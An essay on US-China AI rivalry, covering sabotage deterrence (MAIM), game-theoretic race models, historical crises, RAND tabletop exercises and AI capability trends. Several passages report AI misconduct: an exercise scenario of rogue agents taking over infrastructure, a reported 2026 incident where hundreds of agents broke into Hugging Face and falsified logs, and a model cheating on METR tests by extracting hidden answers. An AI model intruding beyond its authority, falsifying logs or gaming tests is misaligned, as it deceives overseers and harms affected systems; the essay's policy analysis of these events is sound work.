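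Being able to see a rival's project is of little use to a state that cannot stop it. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of sabotage was not credible. According to Mazarr's later summary of their objections, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

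That objection is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry, but weaker against covert sabotage of a single project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on such sabotage being relatively easy, but it may not stay that way. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack, and they expect AI-driven surveillance to make covert sabotage harder. If covert sabotage became impractical, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

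With the earlier numbers, if better defences cut a cyberattack's chance of success to one in four, the attack would be worthwhile only for a government more than 40% sure that the project was a real bid. A government that was only 31% sure after an alarm would then have no attack worth making, and its rival might work this out.

The threat of sabotage could even encourage a state to sprint towards superintelligence. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state able to reach it before an attack could then prevent one. This assumes that superintelligence would quickly produce a working defence. If Fearon is right that AGI will not free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation, sprinting would bring less protection, and a rival would have less reason to sabotage the effort.

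### Where the line lies

Deterrence requires each side to know what will provoke a response. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* breaks deterrence down into a clearly communicated red line, a threatened response and a credible commitment to carry it out, and finds that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. MIRI is promoting its own draft treaty, but others have made the same criticism. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts MAIM with MAD, which has a clear red line. A government knows when a nuclear attack has begun, but it might not know when a rival's research programme has become a bid for dominance.

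States could draw the line at what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is narrower than "a bid for dominance" and covers the kind of work most likely to produce a sudden lead. But AI already does part of this work, and its share could rise gradually. Two rival governments would have to decide how much human involvement was enough, and then find out how much there was in each other's laboratories.

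Mazarr doubts that there will be a single point at which to strike. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields. People would still need time to test even a brilliant system's discoveries, and factories would need time to make its inventions. If he is right, a state waiting for a decisive moment to attack might never see one, and would be starting a conflict over very little if it attacked over a small step instead.

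His forecast is as uncertain as the sudden leap that MAIM assumes. If he is right, sabotage is harder to time and less necessary. If progress is sudden, the line may be clearer, but states may have no time to enforce it.

### From sabotage to war

A government that fears sabotage might decide to attack first. Suppose a state loses 3 if it strikes first, because its rival retaliates, 10 if it is hit first, and nothing if nobody attacks. It would lose less on average by striking if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that its rival is about to. The rival can make the same calculation, and a military exercise or a false report might raise either side's estimate enough for it to attack. AI Frontiers calls this a "preemptive spiral". Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other with near-paranoid intensity.

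Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the logic of Cold War deterrence backwards. MAD was stable because each superpower could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, so neither gained by attacking first, whereas MAIM depends on the first strike succeeding. A supporter could answer that the threat is easier to believe because wrecking a training run is far less terrible than destroying a city. But a government is also more likely to carry out the threat for that reason, and the victim would have to decide how to respond without knowing whether more attacks were coming.

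Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argued that capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right stabilising measures could turn that impulse into deterrence. This is the best defence of MAIM, because it compares sabotage under agreed rules with sabotage without any. It is a weaker reply to Mazarr, who does not think the impulse is inevitable and worries that an official doctrine of sabotage would strengthen it.

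### Root's sequence of games

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Philip Root, RAND, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma in which each state chooses once. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

The payoffs in the table are illustrative and do not come from Root. They show how sabotage can be the better choice in his first game and how two of his later additions could change the result. The Chinese payoffs mirror the American ones.

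| Outcome | American payoff | With "wonder weapons" | With "wonder weapons" and a shared cost of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sabotages | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the US sabotages | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Both sabotage | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Only China sabotages | 1 | −1 | −5 |

In the first version, the United States gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever China does. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a threat can restrain a rival only if the rival expects to be left alone when it holds back. If both states would sabotage each other anyway, holding back would not protect American data centres, so China's threat would give the United States no reason to hold back.

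Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising new arms that might follow an AGI breakthrough. In the illustration, these raise the gain from sabotage from 1 to 3, because the state that stays ahead might get such a weapon and the state it sabotaged might have to face it.

He next adds repetition and finds that it also makes competition worse. In several of the models discussed earlier, the threat of future retaliation could sustain restraint. It may fail to do so here because sabotage can destroy the victim's ability to retaliate. The first version of the game has the same payoffs as the earlier grim trigger example, in which a 90% chance of another round made cheating a mistake. With the same chance, an attacker whose first strike leaves the victim unable to respond gets 4 instead of 3 in every round, for an average total gain of 10. A longer future increases that gain, which makes an early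 attack more attractive.

As the calculation in the previous part would suggest, preemptive strikes then increase the instability further, because each state now has to fear losing its chance to act at all.

Finally, Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These could create the conditions for cooperation, as the last column of the table shows. If a shared danger lowers both states' payoffs by 4 whenever either one resorts to sabotage, a state gets only 2 for attacking a cooperative rival, compared with 3 for leaving it alone. This makes it a coordination game, though mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium. Each state would cooperate only if it were at least 75% sure that the other would.

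Because the danger accumulates, it may outweigh the gain from sabotage only after many rounds of competition. Suppose each state would lose 30 in a disaster, and the chance of one is 2% in the first competitive round and rises by 2 percentage points in each later one. The expected loss in a single round first exceeds the gain of 1 from ordinary sabotage in the second round. It first exceeds the gain of 3 from sabotage with wonder weapons in the sixth, and by then there is a 27% chance that the disaster has already happened.

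The cooperation Root describes is also narrower than an agreement to slow down. It supports nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI out of other hands, which the United States and China could pursue together while still racing each other. Like the other models, his shows what would follow from certain incentives but cannot establish that the two governments have them.

### Making an attack pointless

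A state that fears attack can try to remove its rival's reasons for attacking. Karl Mueller, in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: denial, punishment and reassurance. Denial means making an attack likely to fail, for example by dispersing computers and keeping spare capacity. Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Reassurance means convincing the rival that it has less to fear from the project than it thinks.

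These methods can interfere with one another. A data centre under a mountain is well protected, but a rival may take it for a secret weapons project. A public threat of retaliation may deter an attack but also confirm the rival's belief that the country making it is dangerous. Reassurance avoids both problems, but the rival may not trust it, because a state seeking dominance would make the same promises.

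Denial also conflicts with MAIM, which requires each state's most important projects to remain vulnerable. A state that protected its data centres would weaken the other side's deterrent. The superpowers faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 they agreed to limit their missile defences so that both would remain open to retaliation. An equivalent treaty for AI would require two governments to leave some of their most valuable industrial sites exposed to sabotage. It is hard to imagine either government, or the companies that own the sites, accepting that.

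*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States protect itself, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The country would mainly make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as they change. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AGI develops and to keep as many options open as possible, so the United States would not need to know when AGI would arrive or who would build it.

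Resilience greatly changes the earlier calculation. Suppose protection reduces the loss from being hit first from 10 to 4, and the surviving forces can retaliate strongly enough to make a state that strikes first lose 5. Neither state then has a reason to strike first, even if it is certain that the other will.

Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", adds diplomacy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and could work together on dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its infrastructure and population for attacks and accidents. Mazarr admits there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but thinks they could support further steps.

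His strategy depends on his expectation of gradual progress. He concedes that crossing one profound threshold on the way to superintelligence could change how leaders behave, although he thinks awareness and resilience would still reduce the shock. Mueller and Mazarr also wrote the 2025 commentary with Rehman, so some of the same people produced both the RAND criticisms of MAIM and the RAND alternatives to it.

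Resilience does much more to prevent war than to prevent a race. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy would neither win the race nor limit the pace of progress. A protected data centre can still train a system that its developers cannot control. Inspectors would also find it harder to count computers that are hidden and scattered, so thorough protection against sabotage might make a later agreement to limit AI much harder to verify.

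### Route, substitute or obstacle

The threat of sabotage could lead to agreement if both governments believed it was conditional. Each would need to know which projects the other would attack and trust it to leave the rest alone. They would also need ways to show they were staying within those limits. But a negotiated limit depends mainly on the same things, so MAIM works best between states that have already done much of the bargaining it is supposed to encourage. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that mutual vulnerability can lead to an agreement, but by 1972 both superpowers were already confident they could retaliate.

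Sabotage might delay a dangerous project even without an agreement, as long as such projects are few, large and vulnerable to cyberattack. The delay would be most useful if the rival governments used it to negotiate. Sabotage would be less reliable as a permanent arrangement, because each attack would show the victim what to protect, and better algorithms would let the victim move the work to smaller sites.

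Unless states have already agreed on a line, the threat of sabotage seems more likely to hinder agreement than to help it. A government that expects an attack has good reason to hide its data centres, refuse inspectors and treat foreign researchers as spies, which is the opposite of what a treaty would require. In Root's sequence, too, shared danger makes cooperation possible, after wonder weapons, repetition and preemption have all made the rivalry worse.

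The threat of sabotage is probably more useful for enforcing an agreement than for producing one. A treaty could define the forbidden work and give each side a lawful way to look for it, which would reduce the chance of an attack on a harmless project. But the two governments would still need another reason to sign.

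## Whether crises bring rivals together

A crisis might give two governments a reason to cooperate that the threat of sabotage does not. The crisis could be a "warning shot", an AI incident that alarms governments but leaves them able to respond. In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight futures RAND outlines, the world stops developing AGI after a large AI malfunction.

Crises change policy, but they don't always bring rivals together. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) note that the September 11 attacks reversed the Bush administration's plan to reduce American commitments abroad. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Biden administration's attempt to build "stable and predictable" relations with Moscow.

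### From shock to agreement

A crisis can produce an agreement only if both governments come to see more danger in racing and each knows that the other does too. Their leaders also need enough support at home to make concessions, and a reason to settle before attention moves to other issues.

A frightening event may make AI look more valuable to governments as well as more dangerous. In the RAND model discussed earlier, an accident that raised both governments' estimate of the shared harm from 1 to 3 would turn their prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. But if the accident also showed how powerful AI was, and raised the expected benefit of being first from 10 to 20, the gain from racing would rise from 1.6 to 3.6. The governments would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would probably rush to arm.

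Secrecy can prevent the second step. The RAND report concludes that incentives will favour racing until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks, meaning that each side knows the risks, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In the earlier example of two equally worried governments, both raced because each needed to be 53% sure of the other's restraint but could be at most 50% sure. If a public disaster raised that limit to 80%, both could hold back.

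A hidden disaster would not bring rivals together. Suppose a secret accident in an American laboratory raises Washington's estimate of the harm to 10. Washington would now hold back even if it were only 16% sure that Beijing would too. But Beijing doesn't know about the accident and is still only 50% sure that Washington will hold back, so it races. Washington can predict this, so it races as well.

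Fear after an accident can make restraint easier to defend at home, because voters and legislators may accept concessions they would previously have called weakness. But if they blame the rival for the accident, the same fear makes any concession look like surrender.

Fear also fades. Suppose an accident raises the perceived harm from 1 to 5, and it then falls by 10% each month. At first, each government needs to be 32% sure that the other will show restraint. After three months it needs to be 44% sure, and after nine months 83%. After eleven months, no amount of confidence is enough. Two governments might not have time to negotiate an agreement from nothing, but they could sign one they had already drafted.

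RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become persistent as companies and governments build AI into more systems. In that case, there might never be a single shock that forces a decision. Frequent incidents could keep attention on the danger, or they could make it seem ordinary.

### Agreements that were ready before the crisis

The Cuban Missile Crisis is the best-known case of a crisis that led to cooperation. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Both sides prepared for war. Khrushchev then withdrew the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. Within ten months the two governments agreed to set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

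Each government blamed the other for the crisis, but both leaders came to fear a war that neither had chosen. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's approval, and another American plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Communication was dangerously slow. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be decoded, and he announced the withdrawal of the missiles over Radio Moscow to save time.

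The hotline, a teleprinter link that opened in August 1963, dealt with this problem without requiring either side to give up any weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had recommended a direct link before the crisis, and the crisis seems to have made their suggestion urgent. Both governments used the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

Negotiations on the test ban had begun even earlier, in 1958. In August 1962, two months before the crisis, the United States and Britain proposed a draft that would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. The Soviet Union rejected it. After the crisis, the two sides first tried to ban underground tests as well, but could not agree on the number of inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, while the Americans wanted at least seven. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators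 finished the text in less than two weeks.

The crisis made both leaders more willing to accept a partial ban that each could check from outside the other's territory, but it did not remove the main obstacle to a complete ban. Other pressures also helped, including public alarm about radioactive fallout and Khrushchev's worsening quarrel with China, so nobody can be sure how much the crisis contributed.

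The agreements did not end the arms race either. Both countries continued testing underground, and the Soviet Union went from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to more than 1,000 by 1970. Some of this growth was already planned, but Soviet leaders had also learned from the crisis that being weaker could hurt them.

A year earlier, a crisis between the same two states had instead weakened their existing restraint on nuclear testing. During the confrontation over Berlin in 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of almost three years, and the United States soon followed.

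Chernobyl is a closer parallel to an AI accident. When the reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted one convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and another on emergency assistance. Again, much of the work was already done, because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. The duty to report does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, where states most want secrecy.

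After both the Cuban missile crisis and the Chernobyl disaster, governments reached agreements that they had already partly prepared and that required them to give up little. An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, draws a similar lesson for AI, citing Cold War hotlines in support of building trust through small practical steps instead of attempting a grand bargain.

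### Shocks that sped up competition

The atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed how dangerous nuclear weapons were, and by March 1946 American officials had a detailed plan for international control. The United States presented a version of it, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations that June. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, inspect every country and punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment.

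The United States would destroy its bombs only once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted controls. Under the American plan, Soviet leaders would have had to open their country to inspectors and stop their own programme while the United States still had the only bombs. In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

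Hiroshima also raised the prize as well as the danger, because it showed Stalin how much the bomb was worth. Two weeks after the attack he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build one, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Cooperation was also becoming politically harder for the United States. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had sought atomic secrets. That summer, Congress passed a law that prevented the government from sharing nuclear weapons information even with Britain. A prepared plan and a vivid danger were not enough to produce cooperation while the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union expected to get it.

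Sputnik created no common danger of this kind. Its launch in October 1957 harmed nobody, but it suggested to Americans that they might be behind and that Soviet rockets would soon be able to carry nuclear warheads to their cities. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a military research agency and increased funding for science education.

Even so, Sputnik helped cooperation in one way. It led President Eisenhower to bring more scientists into the White House, and some of them supported the test-ban negotiations that began in 1958. They had little immediate effect on the missile race.

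These cases are too few to establish a general rule, and they differ in many ways besides the crisis. They suggest that a demonstration of power encourages a race more than an accident does. The first AI system with a decisive military use could encourage a race much as Hiroshima did, even if it also frightened everyone. A serious accident involving systems that both countries already had would be more like the situation in 1963, when both superpowers had large arsenals and neither expected an agreement to take away its only chance of getting one.

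### Rehearsing an AI crisis

RAND has been asking officials and experts to respond to imaginary AI crises in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Girven, a member of the team, reported that it ran the exercises 52 times across nine scenarios in about a year, taking up more than 1,400 hours of participants' time. He described the purpose of the exercises as preparedness, not prediction.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a role-playing exercise, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were under way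 around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

Participants' responses in the first half depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
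| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Quickly lock down networks to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

Participants thought the United States could not both mobilise against China around Taiwan and ask for its help in securing the world's networks. Some measures, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centres, made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks. But uncertainty about further attacks led participants to favour more aggressive action.

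Once they knew that a rogue AI was responsible, participants in all four runs said that cooperation with China would be vital and that a back channel set up in advance would help. This is the strongest evidence in the exercises that an AI accident could bring the two countries together. But the scenario told participants who was responsible, which removed the hardest obstacle. Shared danger had not made them trust Beijing either, since they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

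In one run, participants pointed out that a rogue AI of this kind would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A hotline using those networks might fail when the two governments most needed it, or carry messages neither could trust.

Faced with the rogue AI, at least some participants in all four runs wanted plans to develop and deploy AI quickly for cyberdefence. That would be a reasonable response to an attack, but a rival might see it as another step in the race.

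The 50 participants included 17 current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The participants advised an imaginary American president, and there was no Chinese team to accept or reject an offer of help. Smith and colleagues chose a loss-of-control scenario, so the exercises show how Americans might respond to such a crisis, but not how likely it is.

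*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis more like Sputnik. In six runs of the scenario, participants learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year. An American company then said it had already reached AGI and asked the government for support. The news strengthened support for opposite policies. Participants already most worried about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or hold back China's, while those already more worried about safety were prepared to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

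An accident that reveals a weapon can also start a race to acquire it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus and caused a pandemic. Several states and other groups then raced to acquire similar weapons. The race was part of the scenario, not the participants' choice, but an accident that shows what AI can make could plausibly lead to one. The participants' highest priority was better monitoring and early warning of biological threats, which would be useful whether or not rivals cooperate.

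European governments have rehearsed the problem too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. A second model with similar abilities and few safeguards then became freely available, so controlling the company behind FlowGPT was no longer enough.

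These officials saw the crisis as a chance to win money, attention and political support for lasting reforms. But they had backed FlowGPT's developer with public funds, so acting against it meant admitting their own failure. They also depended on the developer for information about the risks. In a real crisis, both problems would give a government reasons to tell its rivals less than they needed to know.

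The officials thought international cooperation was necessary but found negotiations too slow during the crisis. They also spent time debating whether they were in a crisis, because no threshold for one existed. They were unsure whether to share information about threats with potential adversaries or only with trusted allies. Governments could make all of these decisions in advance.

### The AI incidents of 2026

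Governments have faced real incidents, though none as serious as those in the exercises. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed breaches that year.

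In September, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The attack did not start the process that led to this agreement. The two leaders had already discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026).

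The July attack on Hugging Face may have influenced what the talks were about. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed by VOA, said a likely reason to use the channel would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country, which closely describes the attack. But VOA and outside experts made this connection. Bessent presented the dialogue as protection against shared risks and misunderstanding, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Chinese state media on Xi's wish to prevent AI security risks. Neither Bessent nor Xi mentioned the attack in the remarks these outlets carried.

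The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz reported. The leaders were already due to meet that month at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, so the deadline did not obviously come from the attack either. Regular summits can give officials a date to work towards even when there has been no disaster.

There is even less sign that the incidents reduced the desire to win. At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In its account of the Shenzhen meeting, China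 nevertheless promised greater cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*).

On this record, the July attack at most strengthened the case for a modest measure that diplomats were already able to discuss. Both reported targets were outside China, so Beijing had less reason than Washington to see the incidents as its own disaster. The attack also showed that hundreds of agents could work together to break into a company's systems, which a military planner might find useful as well as alarming.

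### When an accident looks like an attack

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed by VOA, divides AI incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour during research and deliberate attacks using AI. Both governments have a reason to work together to prevent the first kind, while the second turns the victim against the attacker. Bessent treated the cyberattacks he linked to Chinese models as the second kind.

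A government may not know at first which kind it is facing. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but the company did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The delay was about as long as the week between the two halves of the Robot Insurgency exercise. If the agents had instead shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might have spent that week deciding how to respond to what looked like an American attack.

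Suppose Beijing would lose 10 points by retaliating for an accident, because it would start a conflict and give up American help in stopping the agents. It would lose 6 by treating a real attack as an accident. Retaliation is then the better choice only if Beijing is more than about 63% sure that the incident was deliberate, so it would retaliate if it were 70% sure.

A prompt American warning could change that, but only if Beijing had reason to believe it. If Beijing expected Washington to send such a warning after 90% of accidents but only 30% of deliberate attacks, receiving one would lower its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from 70% to 44%, and it would hold back. If it thought Washington would claim an accident just as often after a deliberate attack, its estimate would stay at 70%.

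Washington could make its warnings more believable by sharing logs that Chinese experts could check, or by reporting smaller accidents before a large one occurred. Triolo points out that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. Without such a requirement, Washington might not learn of an accident any sooner than Beijing.

Even if Beijing believed an incident was accidental, it could still blame the United States for carelessness. That blame need not prevent cooperation. After Chernobyl, other governments were angry with Moscow for its silence, and their anger helped produce a duty to report nuclear accidents. But those governments did not accuse Moscow of causing the explosion to harm them, and countries were not competing for military supremacy by building nuclear power stations. An American AI accident would probably lead Beijing to demand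 limits on American development, and Washington would have to decide whether Beijing wanted safety or a chance to catch up.

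## How fast capability growth changes the incentives

Governments may also change course without a crisis, because AI keeps improving. Fast growth makes AI look more dangerous, but it also makes AI look more valuable, increases the value of a short lead, and makes falling behind more frightening.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues shows why the net effect is unclear. In the earlier example, where the gain from racing was 1.6 and the shared harm was 3, a state had to be 53% sure of its rival's restraint before it would hold back. If faster growth doubled both quantities, that threshold would stay the same. If it doubled only the harm, the threshold would fall to 27%, but if it doubled only the gain, even certainty would not be enough. When the game is repeated, faster growth also leaves fewer rounds before AGI, which usually makes restraint harder to sustain.

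### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. METR's chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR had earlier estimated seven months. Doubling every four months amounts to eightfold growth in a year, compared with about threefold at the earlier rate.

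In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks. Most of the new estimates fell within the error ranges of the old ones, so the measure does not depend entirely on the choice of tasks. The measure is less reliable for newer models. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

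In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that required judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Deciding what is worth testing is a large part of research, so this weakness limits how far AI could improve itself without people.

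### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The best evidence on this question comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

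The estimate is rough. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. AI was still mainly an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely on its own.

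Progress could keep accelerating, because each better model would speed up work on the next. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) finds that naively extrapolating this acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation rests on about a year of faster progress at one company. Cotra works at METR but did not work on its report. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae notes that it was not confident about this.

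OpenAI's figures show fast but uneven progress. Its agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They succeed at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, but only 25% of jobs writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff said most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models still came from people. Progress across the frontier as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic's. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index that has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

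In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. This weakens the case for superintelligence within a year. It does not contradict METR's finding about Anthropic, which concerned well-defined tasks. Naam also uses little data from Anthropic because the company has published less.

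A government trying to judge an American developer's pace from outside therefore faces a wide range of possibilities.

### The gap between the United States and China

The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, or seven on average. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concludes that the gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, as Business Today (2026) reported. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7% ahead. The gap in May 2023 was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

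These findings are partly compatible, because a small gap in scores can take months to close. But they conflict on whether a Chinese model has led since 2023, presumably because they are based on different tests.

The faster AI improves, the more a seven-month lead is worth. If time horizons double every seven months, the leader's models can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's. If they double every four months, the tasks can be more than three times as long. The lead would also grow if only the leader's progress accelerated. If American companies doubled their pace while Chinese companies kept to the old one, the Americans would make two years' progress at the old rate in one year, and the gap would grow from seven months to 19.

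Chinese companies would probably speed up too, since they can use AI in their own research. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. A country that falls behind can therefore work with tools only slightly out of date, although the leader's newest models may be secret.

Each government can find evidence that it is about to lose ground. Washington can point to how quickly its lead over China has narrowed since 2023. Beijing can point to American private investment in AI, which The Next Web puts at 23 times China's, and to the acceleration at Anthropic.

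### A promise the rising state cannot make

Fear of losing ground can lead to conflict even if neither government misjudges the other. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon reasoned that because war is costly, there should usually be a settlement both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem, in which one side will later have the power and the motive to break the bargain. Robert Powell, in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), argued that large, rapid shifts in power make such bargains fail. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can keep its rival satisfied with concessions along the way.

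Suppose two states will divide 100 units of wealth and influence over ten years, 10 each year. State A is stronger today but expects AI to make state B the stronger one within a year. If A attacks now, it secures 60 units and leaves B 40, but the fighting destroys 15 units of each side's share, so A ends up with 45 and B with 25.

If A waits, B will be strong enough from the second year on to limit A to 30% of the remaining 90 units, or 27. Even if B gave up all 10 units in the first year, A would get only 37 in total, so A does better by attacking.

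Both states would be better off if A could trust B's promise never to take more than half, because each would then get 50. But by the second year B could take 70%, and A would have lost its chance to fight on favorable terms. A foresees this, so it does not believe the promise, even if B's present leaders mean it. A attacks instead, which destroys 30 units that the two could have shared.

The outcome depends on how far power shifts in that first year. If B's rise reduced A's share only to 45%, A could expect 40.5 from the later years, and B could keep the peace by conceding 4.5 of the first year's 10. Concessions can prevent the attack as long as A expects to keep a share of at least about 39%.

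Either country could be state A. The United States might fear that China will catch up and pass it, while China might fear that American AI will start improving itself and put the United States beyond reach. China could fear this even if it is behind today, because it only has to expect its position to get worse. Because the pace of progress is so uncertain, both governments could be afraid at once. A government could also act first without going to war, by cutting off its rival's chips, sabotaging its data centres or racing harder. Each of these would give the rival more reason to act as well.

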